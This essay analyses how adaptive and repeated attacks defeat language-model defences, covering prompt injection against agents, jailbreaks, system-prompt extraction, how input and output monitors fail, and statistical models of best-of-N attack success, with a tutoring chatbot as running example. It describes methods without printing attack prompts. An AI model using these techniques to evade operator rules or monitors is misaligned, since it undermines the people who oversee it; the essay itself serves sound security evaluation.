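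Searching for attacks is also harder in text than in images, because pixels can change by tiny amounts that a gradient can guide, while text changes by a whole word or symbol at a time. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that automated attacks on images consistently beat people at finding the worst case, but that skilled people still beat automated attacks on language models. A language model that survives an automated attack has therefore passed a weaker test than an image classifier that survives PGD. Tests overstated the strength of image defences even when researchers had a good search method, so scores for language models could overstate robustness by more.

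Success is also harder to define for language models. An image classifier's answer either matches the label or doesn't, but deciding whether a reply is "harmful" takes judgment. If researchers leave that decision to a second language model, an attack may fool both models. This is less of a problem for operator rules that a short program can check.

Even the rules for testing image classifiers fairly are difficult to apply to chatbots. Chatbots usually produce somewhat random replies, which alone would exclude them from RobustBench. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a second team may be unable to repeat the first team's attack on the same system.

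The comparison is arguably too pessimistic. The image studies mostly gave the attacker the network's weights and plenty of computing time. Athalye and colleagues considered it meaningless to cap an attacker at a few thousand steps, but a chatbot's operator can limit messages and suspend accounts. Access made a difference even with images. One of AutoAttack's four attacks uses only the scores that the network gives each category, not the weights. With up to 5,000 queries per picture, it left the model from Mądry and colleagues with 53.1% accuracy, compared with 44.0% under all four attacks together. A pupil has less information than that attack uses and will send far fewer messages.

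A language model may also have an easier task in one way. Rando and colleagues report the view that preventing a particular behaviour in every context could be simpler than giving the right label in every context. The tutor has many acceptable replies and can give a hint when in doubt, but a classifier must choose the correct category for each altered picture.

Most pupils are not searching for the worst case. Image researchers treat robustness without an attacker as a separate problem. RobustBench has separate leaderboards for pictures altered in ways that can occur naturally, and Croce and colleagues score these by average accuracy. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is a static test set of realistic requests, which is probably a better guide than any worst-case figure to how the chatbot will respond to a pupil who asks once.

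That reply is convincing for the typical user, but the fixed test is still a poor measure of security, because some users persist and share what works. A failed attack proves little as a matter of logic, so the point applies to language models as much as to image classifiers. The sizes of the drops seen in image classifiers don't carry over in the same way, because they depended on attackers having the weights and a good search method. The drops for language-model defences have to be measured separately, as several of the same researchers did in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

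## What attackers gain from feedback

Someone who sees a chatbot refuse can use the refusal to write a better second prompt. Automated attacks on language models do this in a loop. The attacker proposes a prompt, observes the reply, scores how close it came to the goal, and revises the prompt, a step that a static test set leaves out. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most adaptive attacks as versions of this loop, whether a program or a person runs them.

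A pupil trying to get a solution from the maths tutor follows the same loop informally. If the tutor declines and offers to check the pupil's factoring instead, the pupil learns that this way of asking did not work and can work out roughly what the hidden rule covers.

### Verdicts, replies and scores

A bare verdict of pass or fail gives an attacker something to work with, but not much. If a share p of attempts succeeds, the average information in one verdict, measured in bits, is

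H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. If a tutor gives in on 2% of attempts, a verdict carries H(p) ≈ 0.14 bits on average. This is low because most verdicts are refusals, which the pupil already expected and which carry only about 0.03 bits each. The average rises as the attacker improves, reaching one bit when half the attempts succeed.

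An attacker can learn much more from the text of a reply than from whether the model kept the rule. A tutor told not to give the answer might respond to one request with a general reminder to show some working and to another with every step except the last. It has kept the rule both times, but the pupil can see which request came closer to getting the answer.

Nasr and colleagues built an automated search for attacks. With only pass-or-fail results, their program could not distinguish promising failures from hopeless ones, so the search was close to random. The probabilities that the target model gave to particular words were not useful either. They therefore gave the program the target's replies and had a separate model grade each attempt from 1 to 10.

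Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, estimate how the number of attempts depends on what the attacker can see. In their model, each reply leaks I bits about something the attacker wants to know, and the attacker accepts a probability ε of getting it wrong. The number of queries N must then satisfy

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

If ε is 1%, the attacker needs about 6.6 bits, which takes roughly 660 queries at 0.01 bits per query, or 66 at 0.1. The formula models an attack as identifying one fixed hidden fact, which fits extracting a system prompt better than searching for a prompt that works.

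They then attacked seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, to extract system prompts, obtain harmful replies or recover text that a model had been trained to forget. Attackers who saw only the replies needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the probabilities the model gave each word needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's full reasoning needed a few dozen. The models are now old, so the counts themselves may not carry over to current chatbots.

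For attackers who revised their prompts in response to feedback, doubling the information in each reply roughly halved the number of queries they needed, as the formula predicts. Attackers who only reworded a fixed set of starting prompts needed far more queries, and more information per reply helped them little.

A score can also mislead the attacker. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times. This worked because language models tend to continue a repetition, so the high score was not evidence of a weakness in the defence. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand to exclude cases like this.

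### Twelve published defences

In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences. Three add or rearrange text in the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four use a separate detector, and two rely on a check supposedly hidden from the attacker. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence, and their success rate exceeded 90% against most of them.

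One method was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to favour outputs that earned high scores. For each task, an attacking model ran 32 sessions of five attempts and received the target's reply and a score after every attempt, so it could learn both within and across sessions. This attacker succeeded on 98% of tasks against one jailbreak defence and 100% against another.

The attacker's progress against Data Sentinel, one of the two defences with a hidden check, shows why partial success matters. The target immediately rejected the attacker's early prompts, so the scores were uniformly low. Midway through training, the attacker found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly improved them.

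The automated search provides the clearest comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran it on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles tasks such as messaging and travel booking while reading content that may contain planted instructions. The fixed attack was a standard template supplied with the benchmark. The adaptive attacker could send up to 800 queries per scenario, and succeeded if any of them worked. Without any added defence, the results were:

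| Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The medians cover only scenarios in which the attack eventually succeeded. For GPT-5 Mini this leaves out a quarter of the scenarios, and including them would raise the median above 58.

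MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained to resist injections. The training cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%. It cut the adaptive attacker's success rate only from 100% to 96%, although the median number of queries rose from 14 to 37.

The fixed attack ranked the four models in an order consistent with the adaptive results. GPT-5 Mini resisted it every time and also held up best against the adaptive attacker. But the fixed attack did not show how vulnerable each model was. A developer who saw it succeed 0% of the time against GPT-5 Mini would have had no reason to expect the adaptive attacker to succeed 75% of the time.

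Adding defences to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini produced less uniform results than the headline figure of 90% suggests:

| Added defence | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 39% |
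| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 89% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard, a detector, gave Gemini the most protection, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Spotlighting, which uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, lowered the attacker's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% without worsening the model's performance on ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences of this kind offer no improvement over the undefended model. This conclusion fits their results for Gemini and Llama better than those for GPT-5 Mini.

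The researchers expect that a larger budget, such as several parallel searches, would also defeat GPT-5 Mini. This is plausible, because they ran only one search per scenario and results varied a lot between runs. A longer search might help less, since success usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. People did better than the program, and eventually beat every defence in a contest the researchers ran alongside these experiments.

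In these comparisons, the adaptive attacker had more attempts than the fixed template, a capable model to write its prompts, and feedback, so the jump from 0% to 75% cannot be attributed to feedback alone.

### Knowing how the defence works

Attackers can also adapt to a defence's design before they see any replies. MELON looks for injections by running the agent a second time with a different request and comparing its actions in the two runs. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios using feedback alone, with no information about how the defence worked. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the design, the rate rose to 95%.

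In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) gave attackers even more information, with full details of each defence and the weights of both the agent and the defence. The attackers could use these to calculate which changes to a planted text would help. The researchers tested eight defences on 100 cases, using agents built on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence they tried on either agent.

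Without any defence, ordinary injections succeeded against the Llama agent only 9% of the time. The defended agent was therefore much less secure under adaptive attack than the undefended agent had appeared in a standard test.

Two of the defences show how much it helped to tailor the attack. One filter rejects text that looks like gibberish, which automated attacks on language models often produce. Another defence rewrites incoming text in the hope of breaking up whatever the attacker has planted. Zhan and colleagues compared attacks optimised for an undefended agent with attacks optimised for each defence:

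| Defence | Agent | Attack that ignores the defence | Attack tailored to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Gibberish filter | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Rewriting | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Rewriting | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

Both columns come from automated attacks with access to the model's weights. A tester could therefore run a sophisticated attack and still greatly overestimate a defence if the attack was not aimed at that defence. Tramèr and colleagues found the same mistake in tests of image classifiers.

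The attacks improved most on the step that Zhan and colleagues optimised for. Stealing data took two actions, retrieving it and sending it out, but they optimised the planted text only for the first. Success on the second rose by much less.

These results are a poor guide to current commercial chatbots. Both models are small and old, and few attackers have the weights of the system they attack. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defence separately, but an operator might combine several.

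### Rules set by an operator

Most of the evidence so far concerns planted instructions or attempts to obtain harmful content. Kariyappa and Suh (2026) of NVIDIA studied instruction priority directly in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*. They tested whether a model could follow higher-priority rules more reliably by checking itself.

They tried two kinds of check. An input monitor is a second run of the same model that reads the conversation while the first run writes its reply. If the monitor finds that the latest message conflicts with a higher-priority instruction, the system discards the reply, adds a warning and starts again. An output monitor reads the finished draft and, if the draft breaks a rule, has the model rewrite it.

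For the static test, Kariyappa and Suh used conflicts from IHEval and inserted up to eight unrelated exchanges between the operator's rule and the user's conflicting request. For the adaptive test, they used 160 examples from IH-Challenge, ten from each of 16 categories. An attacking model, Gemma 4 31B, had up to eight attempts at each example. After each attempt, it received the target's reply, whether the target had followed the rule, and a rough result from the grader. It did not have access to the protected text of the system prompt or the target's reasoning.

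On GPT-5.3, the output monitor reduced failures on the static rule-following test by 86%. Under adaptive attack, the input monitor did best, reducing successful attacks by 45%, compared with 30% for the output monitor. All three reductions are relative to the unprotected model. If attacks succeeded on 40% of examples without a monitor, a 45% reduction would lower that to 22%.

The gap between 86% and 45% does not isolate the effect of feedback, because the two tests also use different rules and graders. Many of the static conflicts are about simple formatting, such as capital letters or the number of bullet points, so the adaptive examples might have been harder for the monitors even if the attacker had not learned from feedback.

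The two monitors failed in different ways. When attacks succeeded despite the input monitor, it had nearly always detected the conflict and warned the model, which still broke the rule. The output monitor usually failed by missing the violation and accepting the draft. An operator who measured only how often the input monitor detected conflicts would have greatly overestimated the protection it gave.

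A simple reminder to follow the instruction hierarchy also looked more effective in the static test, where it sharply reduced rule-following failures. Under adaptive attack, it helped the Gemma model, made almost no difference to GPT-5.3 and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more vulnerable.

### The same number of attempts, with and without feedback

A fairer way to measure the effect of feedback is to keep the tasks and models fixed and change only what the attacker can see. Jain, Hartmann and Li came closest to this in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026). They built 21 scenarios in which a model has a job, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets, and an attacker controls part of what the model reads. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender across 945 runs.

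The attacker had up to 15 attempts per run. It could see its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and feedback from the program that scored them. The defender started afresh each time, as a chatbot would if a user kept opening new conversations. Jain and colleagues then calculated how many runs would have succeeded if they had stopped earlier:

| Attempts allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
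|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after the first attempt would have detected almost no failures in any of the three models. The success rate was still rising when the attacker ran out of attempts. Jain and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 attempts, slightly higher than these revised figures. A broader scoring check, which looks for protected text anywhere in the reply, raises the overall success rate from 11.4% to 16.1%.

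More attempts would have produced some extra successes even if the attacker had learned nothing. To separate this effect from learning, Jain and colleagues ran an experiment on three of the scenarios. Both attackers had 15 attempts, but only one could see its earlier attempts and the replies. That attacker succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, while the other succeeded in none. Two of the 13 successes arguably should not count, because the attacker had actually repaired the code that was approved, but 11 against none is still a large difference.

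This is the best evidence here that feedback itself matters, but the sample is small. With no successes in 36 runs, the true success rate without feedback could still be as high as about 10%. The experiment also removed both the replies and the attacker's record of its earlier attempts. Without that record, an attacker may write much the same prompt 15 times, so some of the advantage of feedback could come from avoiding repetition rather than from reading the replies.

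The benefit also depended on which model was attacking. With the record available, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 11 of 18 runs and GPT-5.4 in two of 18. The difference may reflect how well each model used the feedback or how often it refused to write attacks, which Jain and colleagues note models sometimes do.

The choice of scenarios may make first attempts look weaker than they usually are. The benchmark's designers revised the scenarios so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds. That is sensible for a benchmark of adaptive attacks, but a random sample of operators' rules might show a smaller difference between the first attempt and the fifteenth.

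### Feedback for the defender

A defender can also learn from failed attacks. In another experiment on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues let the defending model see the earlier rounds, and the attacker's successes fell from 31 of 54 runs to 17. When they also told the attacker that it was in one continuing conversation, it succeeded in eight.

This is encouraging for a tutor that can see a pupil's previous attempts in the same chat. But a pupil can remove that advantage by starting a new chat, unless the product keeps a record across chats.

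A defence can protect one kind of rule against an adaptive attacker and do nothing for another. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the model to distrust later additions that contradict earlier material. In two scenarios where the attacker claimed false authority, successes fell from 23 of 90 runs to none, even though the attacker still had up to 15 attempts and could revise its prompts. In a scenario about protecting another user's password, the attacker succeeded in 18 of 45 runs both with and without the paragraph.

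Developers now run adaptive attacks against their own products. In December 2025, OpenAI described a security update to its Atlas browser agent, made after an internal automated attacker discovered a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning so that it "learns from its own successes and failures" (quoted in ITPro). OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently work. This resembles the adversarial training that held up best for image classifiers.

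### What laboratory attackers see that users do not

Many of these attackers had information that a deployed chatbot doesn't give its users. Zhan and colleagues' attackers had the model's weights. When Nasr and colleagues attacked detectors, they passed the detector's confidence score back to the attacker. Kariyappa and Suh's attacker and the one in *Adaptive Adversaries* received a verdict from the grader after each attempt.

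Not being told whether an attack worked matters little to a pupil who gets an answer out of a tutoring model, because the pupil can check it in the original equation. It matters more to someone trying to extract a confidential document, who may have no way to check that the text is real. Someone who plants instructions on a web page doesn't see the model's replies, but could make up for this by practising on their own account with the same product.

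Attackers can also produce some of the missing feedback themselves. In Nasr and colleagues' search, a model on the attacker's side graded what the target had done from 1 to 10, and anyone who can read the target's replies could set up something similar. So the objection is stronger for attacks that need weights or a detector's scores than for those that need only replies. Jain and colleagues withheld the replies and the grader's verdict together, so their experiment does not show how much the verdict adds.

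Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. Their success rates are for a determined, well-equipped attacker, and a typical pupil would do much worse.

### Defences that fix the plan first

In their AgentDojo experiments, Nasr and colleagues left out systems that decide on their actions before reading any untrusted content, so the 12 defences do not represent every kind available. When asked to summarise a web page, such a system commits in advance to opening the page and writing a summary, so an instruction hidden on the page cannot add a step such as sending an email.

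Nasr and colleagues left out systems that limit what the agent can do, explaining that attacks on them would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. This makes sense for a study of how well attackers can search, but it means the results do not show that every defence fails against an adaptive attacker. For some tasks, these limits remove the opportunity the attacker is searching for.

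Many useful tasks require an agent to read something before it can decide what to do, as when a user asks it to carry out the requests in an email. Nasr and colleagues say that these protective designs suit a limited range of tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can accomplish. They suggest testing the designs on scenarios where the plan has to depend partly on what the agent reads.

Fixing the plan would do little for the maths tutor, because the untrusted text is the pupil's message, which the tutor has to read before it can help. The tutor's rule also concerns what it writes, so restricting its actions would not stop it from writing the solution. An operator could keep the solution out of the system prompt, but a capable model can solve the equation itself.

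## How success grows with repeated attempts

A pupil whose request for the solution is refused may still get it by pasting the same request into new chats, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. This is much cruder than an attack in which a program reads each reply and revises its prompt, but its effect is easier to calculate.

### One rule

Suppose each attempt breaks a rule with probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. The rule survives one attempt with probability 1 − p and k attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that it breaks at least once is therefore

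1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a tutor gives away the answer in 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a pupil has an 18% chance of getting it at least once in ten attempts, 64% in 50 and 87% in 100. The chance passes 50% at 35 attempts. Halving the tutor's failure rate to 1% only roughly doubles that number, to 69.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Attempts within a single chat are not, because the model can see its earlier refusals, so the pupil has to start a new chat each time. The attempts must also be able to turn out differently. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of its attacks sent an identical prompt 100 times to a model with its randomness switched off. Every reply was genuine, but the 100 attempts amounted to only one. The researchers turned the randomness back on, reran the whole experiment, and now recommend that testers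 count the distinct replies they receive.

### Three chatbots with the same score

A set of conflict tests covers many rules, and some are easier to break than others. If rule i breaks with probability pᵢ on each attempt, then the expected share of n rules that break at least once in k attempts each is

S(k) = [(1 − (1 − p₁)ᵏ) + … + (1 − (1 − pₙ)ᵏ)] / n

With k = 1, this is the average failure rate on a single attempt, or 100% minus the adherence score.

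Consider three hypothetical chatbots that each fail 1% of single attempts on average. In the first, every rule has the same probability of breaking on a single attempt, p = 1%. In the second, p varies between rules according to a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has a mean of 0.1/(0.1 + 9.9) = 1%. This chatbot has a few weak rules and many very strong ones, and about half of its rules break less than once in 10,000 attempts. In the third, one rule in ten has p = 10% and the others never fail.

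| Attempts at each rule | Every rule at 1% | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | One rule in ten at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 21.7% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 37.3% | 10.0% |

A single-attempt score does not distinguish these chatbots, and a few repeats hardly help. The second and third have the same average and variance in p, so their results for two attempts are exactly equal. After ten attempts, their results are still within half a point of each other.

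The second chatbot's curve flattens because the weak rules break early and leave the strong ones behind, without any rule becoming stronger. If the rules' chances of breaking on each attempt follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a rule that has survived k attempts breaks on the next one with an average probability of α/(α + β + k). In this example, that is 1% at the start, 0.5% after ten failed attempts and 0.1% after 90.

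For any mixture of rules with an average single-attempt failure rate of m, success within k attempts must satisfy

m ≤ S(k) ≤ 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

The upper limit applies when all rules are equally weak, and the lower limit applies when a share m of the rules always break and the rest never do. If a developer reports only an adherence score of 99%, the attack success rate over 100 attempts could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 63%. Evaluators often apply the formula for a single rule to a test-set average, which gives the upper limit and usually overstates the danger.

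An operator who cares about one rule might still prefer the first chatbot to the third. If the third chatbot is weak on that rule, a pupil has a better than even chance of getting it to break the rule within seven attempts.

### Measured systems with similar scores

Real systems differ in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests against small open-weight models with different defences. These included a separate classifier that screens each request, a self-check in which the model assesses the request before answering, and a method that rewords the request several times and takes a vote on the replies. The attacker either sent the same disguised prompt repeatedly or made random superficial changes to the request each time.

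The last column below applies the single-rule formula to the average, to show what would have happened if all 100 requests had been equally likely to succeed:

| Model and defence | Attack | Per attempt | Within 10 | Within 100 | Within 100 if all were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, classifier | Fixed prompt | 2.87% | 5.3% | 6% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, self-check | Fixed prompt | 1.77% | 9.9% | 22% | 83% |
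| Llama 3.1 8B, classifier | Random changes | 1.60% | 8.7% | 23% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B, rewording | Random changes | 1.90% | 12.5% | 41% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B, rewording | Fixed prompt | 2.75% | 18.5% | 54% | 94% |

The first and last rows have almost the same success rate per attempt, but the attacker eventually succeeded on nine times as many requests in the last row. The researchers collected these results in more than one round and warn against comparing rounds closely, since a result can shift by a few requests. Such shifts are far too small to explain a gap of 48 requests.

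The classifier results suggest one reason the curves differ. A classifier that gives the same verdict on the same text will block a fixed prompt every time or let it through every time, so repeating the prompt gains little. Changing the prompt randomly gets the attacker a new verdict on each attempt. Randomly changed prompts succeeded less often per attempt than the fixed prompt (1.60% against 2.87%), but eventually succeeded on almost four times as many requests.

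A self-check has a different weakness, because the model generates the verdict along with its answer and the verdict can vary even when the prompt does not. On Gemma 2 9B, the self-check stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, but a persistent attacker still got 12 out of 100 requests past it. A classifier that stopped only 95.6% of attempts let ten through. Zhang and colleagues recommend screening requests in a separate step that gives the same verdict every time it sees the same request, though they did not measure how much this would slow responses or how many harmless requests it would refuse.

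The US government has found a similar effect in AI agents. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes tests on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers used an extended version of AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Nasr and colleagues ran their automated search. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. When the testers made 25 attempts at each attack, the average rose to 80%.

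That rise is smaller than it would be if every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, because nearly all attacks would then have succeeded within 25 attempts. Even an attack with a 10% chance per attempt would fail 25 times in a row only about 7% of the time, so the 20% that still failed must have been largely attacks that hardly ever worked. CAISI did find that some of the five tasks had success rates well above the average and others well below it.

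The same document also reports that testers raised the success rate from 11% to 81% by developing new attacks for this particular model and trying them on user tasks they had held back. The increase from 57% to 80%, by contrast, came from repeating existing attacks.

### Why the average can follow a power law

The best-known data on repeated attempts come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). They took 159 harmful requests and tried up to 10,000 random superficial variations of each, without using the replies to choose the next one. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they succeeded on 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. The models tested are long out of date, but the shape of the curve is still interesting because it suggests that some requests were much harder than others. If all had been equally difficult, a success rate of 41% within 100 attempts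 would have meant more than 99% within 1,000.

The random changes contributed much of the success. With 500 attempts at each request, they did 3.5 to 22 times as well as sending the original text repeatedly, depending on the model. With the models' randomness set to zero, repeating the original text brought almost no improvement.

Hughes and colleagues found that the average success rate roughly followed a power law. In the notation used above,

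−log S(k) ≈ a k⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants that depend on the model. When S(k) is close to 1, −log S(k) is almost the same as the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. Under a power law with b = 0.3, for example, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to halve that share.

This was puzzling because the formula for one rule predicts exponential decay, which is much faster. Each further attempt multiplies the rule's chance of survival by 1 − p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on the Best-of-N data and on language models attempting mathematics problems. The curve for each prompt or problem was exponential, as expected, but the average over all of them usually followed a power law.

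Their explanation is that some prompts have extremely small values of p. After many attempts, nearly all the prompts still without a success come from this group, and the average depends on how many of them there are. A prompt has a good chance of going k attempts without a success only if its p is below roughly 1/k. If the share of prompts with p below 1/k shrinks as a power of k, so does the share still without a success.

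The theorem makes this exact. Let g(p) be the density of p across prompts, meaning how thickly the prompts are spread around each value of p. Suppose that near p = 0

g(p) ≈ C pᵇ⁻¹

for some positive constants b and C. Then for large k

−log S(k) ≈ C Γ(b) k⁻ᵇ

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. Since b is fixed, Γ(b) is just a constant. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild technical conditions: if the average follows this power law, the density near zero must have this form. In words, the average follows a power law if and only if the density of hard prompts near p = 0 does too.

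A Beta(α, β) distribution satisfies the condition with b = α. For the second chatbot, b is 0.1, so halving the share of unbroken rules eventually takes about a thousand times as many attempts. The first chatbot has no rules near p = 0, so its curve is exponential. The third has rules with p exactly 0, which the theorem does not cover, and its curve levels off at 10%.

One model in the Best-of-N data, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. The attack succeeded on every prompt within the available attempts, and the average success rate rose faster than a power law allows. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this model lacked the group of very hard prompts, as their theorem would predict.

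### Projecting from a hundred attempts to a thousand

Within the number of attempts a tester has actually made, the curve needs no assumption about the distribution of p. If c of n attempts at a rule succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) here means the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n would all be failures. Averaging the result over rules gives an estimate of S(k) for any k up to n.

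To project beyond n attempts, the tester has to guess how many of the rules that never broke still have a small chance of breaking. A rule that survives 100 attempts could have p = 0, but a rule with p = 1% would also survive 100 attempts 37% of the time. The simplest projection puts the observed rate c/n into the single-rule formula. This treats every rule without a failure as unbreakable, so it tends to overstate the system's safety.

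Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a better method. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, estimate α from n attempts at each request, and project to a larger number N with

1 − S(N) ≈ (1 − S(n)) (n/N)ᵅ

The method does well on the second chatbot, which satisfies the assumption. After 100 attempts, 78.3% of its rules are unbroken. With α = 0.1, the formula predicts that 62% will still be unbroken after 1,000 attempts, close to the correct figure of 63%.

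Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using 12 combinations of attack, model and grader. From 100 attempts, they predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple projection. The largest error was about six points. The method tended to understate the risk slightly, with predictions that were too low in nine of the 12 combinations.

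A test that allows few attempts can rank attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random text changes succeeded less often than a trained attack program on the first attempt, but had succeeded more often by the fifteenth.

These tests were on fairly vulnerable systems. Within 1,000 attempts, the attacks succeeded on between 72% and 100% of requests, depending on the combination. An operator who starts from an adherence score of 98% is more interested in systems where attacks fail on most requests. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of the Beta method on their self-check results, and it performed poorly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted curve gave a success rate of 55.3% within 100 attempts, but they had measured 67%. Its projection for 1,000 attempts was 64.5%, still below the 67% measured at 100.

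They blame the shape of the distribution, in which some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and a long tail rarely succeeded. Unlike the version Feng and colleagues recommend, theirs also added a group of requests that can never succeed and did not tie the projection to the result measured at 100 attempts. It is therefore a weaker test of the original method, but it shows that a Beta curve can fit badly.

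The third chatbot has the same average and variance as the second, so a Beta curve matched to those two quantities would predict that 22% of its rules break within 100 attempts and 37% within 1,000. The correct figure is 10% in both cases. Tying the curve to the measured 10% would correct the prediction for 100 attempts, but the method would still wrongly predict that more rules break after that.

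In *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026), Biroli rejects the power law itself. In the paper, the exponent b rises steadily with the number of attempts, from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000. Biroli assumes that p follows a roughly log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely hard prompts than a Beta distribution. The surviving prompts therefore disappear faster than any fixed power law would predict.

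Biroli fitted this model to 100 variations of each prompt and used it to project results for 10,000. For two Qwen models, its estimates of the share of prompts still unbroken were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. Beta fits to the same data were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and their accuracy differed only when fewer than one prompt in a thousand remained unbroken.

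The experiments used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments varied the prompt by adding noise to the model's internal representation of it, which a user of a deployed chatbot cannot do. A smaller experiment with text changes supported the same kind of model for how success grows with repeated attempts.

A related argument concerns what happens after very many attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that the failure of a strong attack can switch from a power law to exponential decay. The share of prompts still unbroken after k attempts then takes the form

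1 − S(k) ≈ C k⁻ᵛ e⁻ᵘᵏ

where u is above zero if even the safest prompts keep some minimum chance of producing a forbidden reply. They saw this switch on a small Llama model, while a stronger commercial model stayed close to a power law.

Biroli attributes such a switch to the size of the dataset. Any finite set has a hardest prompt, and once the attacker has broken nearly all the others, the curve follows that prompt's exponential decay. When Biroli repeated the calculation with smaller random subsets of prompts, the switch came earlier, which is good evidence for this explanation in those experiments. Biroli says only that the earlier results are consistent with it.

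In both explanations, exponential decay begins when the hardest prompts still have a measurable chance of success. They differ on whether a larger collection would contain harder prompts and so postpone the switch to exponential decay. An operator with five rules necessarily has a small collection, and the exponential curve for the hardest of those rules may be what matters.

In testing the tutor, making enough attempts matters more than choosing between these distributions. The Beta and log-normal curves give similar answers for a few hundred attempts when both fit the data. A projection from 100 attempts to 1,000 is reasonable if the fitted curve also reproduces the measured results. A projection to 10,000 depends heavily on rules that the tutor has never broken in testing.

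Grading errors can distort all of these curves. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of acceptable replies as failures, and its errors are independent, 63% of perfectly secure rules will appear to break within 100 attempts. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every apparent success by hand for this reason. Biroli had people check replies from one Qwen model that an automated grader had marked as unsafe, and they judged only 14% harmful. For a second grader, the figure was 79%. Zhang and colleagues counted 67 broken requests on Llama 3.1 8B, but only 24 when they included only replies with usable detail.

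### Curves for operators' rules

Most of these results concern requests for harmful content, which developers train models to refuse regardless of what an operator says. But an operator's rule may forbid something harmless, such as solving a pupil's equation, and there is no obvious reason to expect the chances of breaking such a rule to follow the same distribution.

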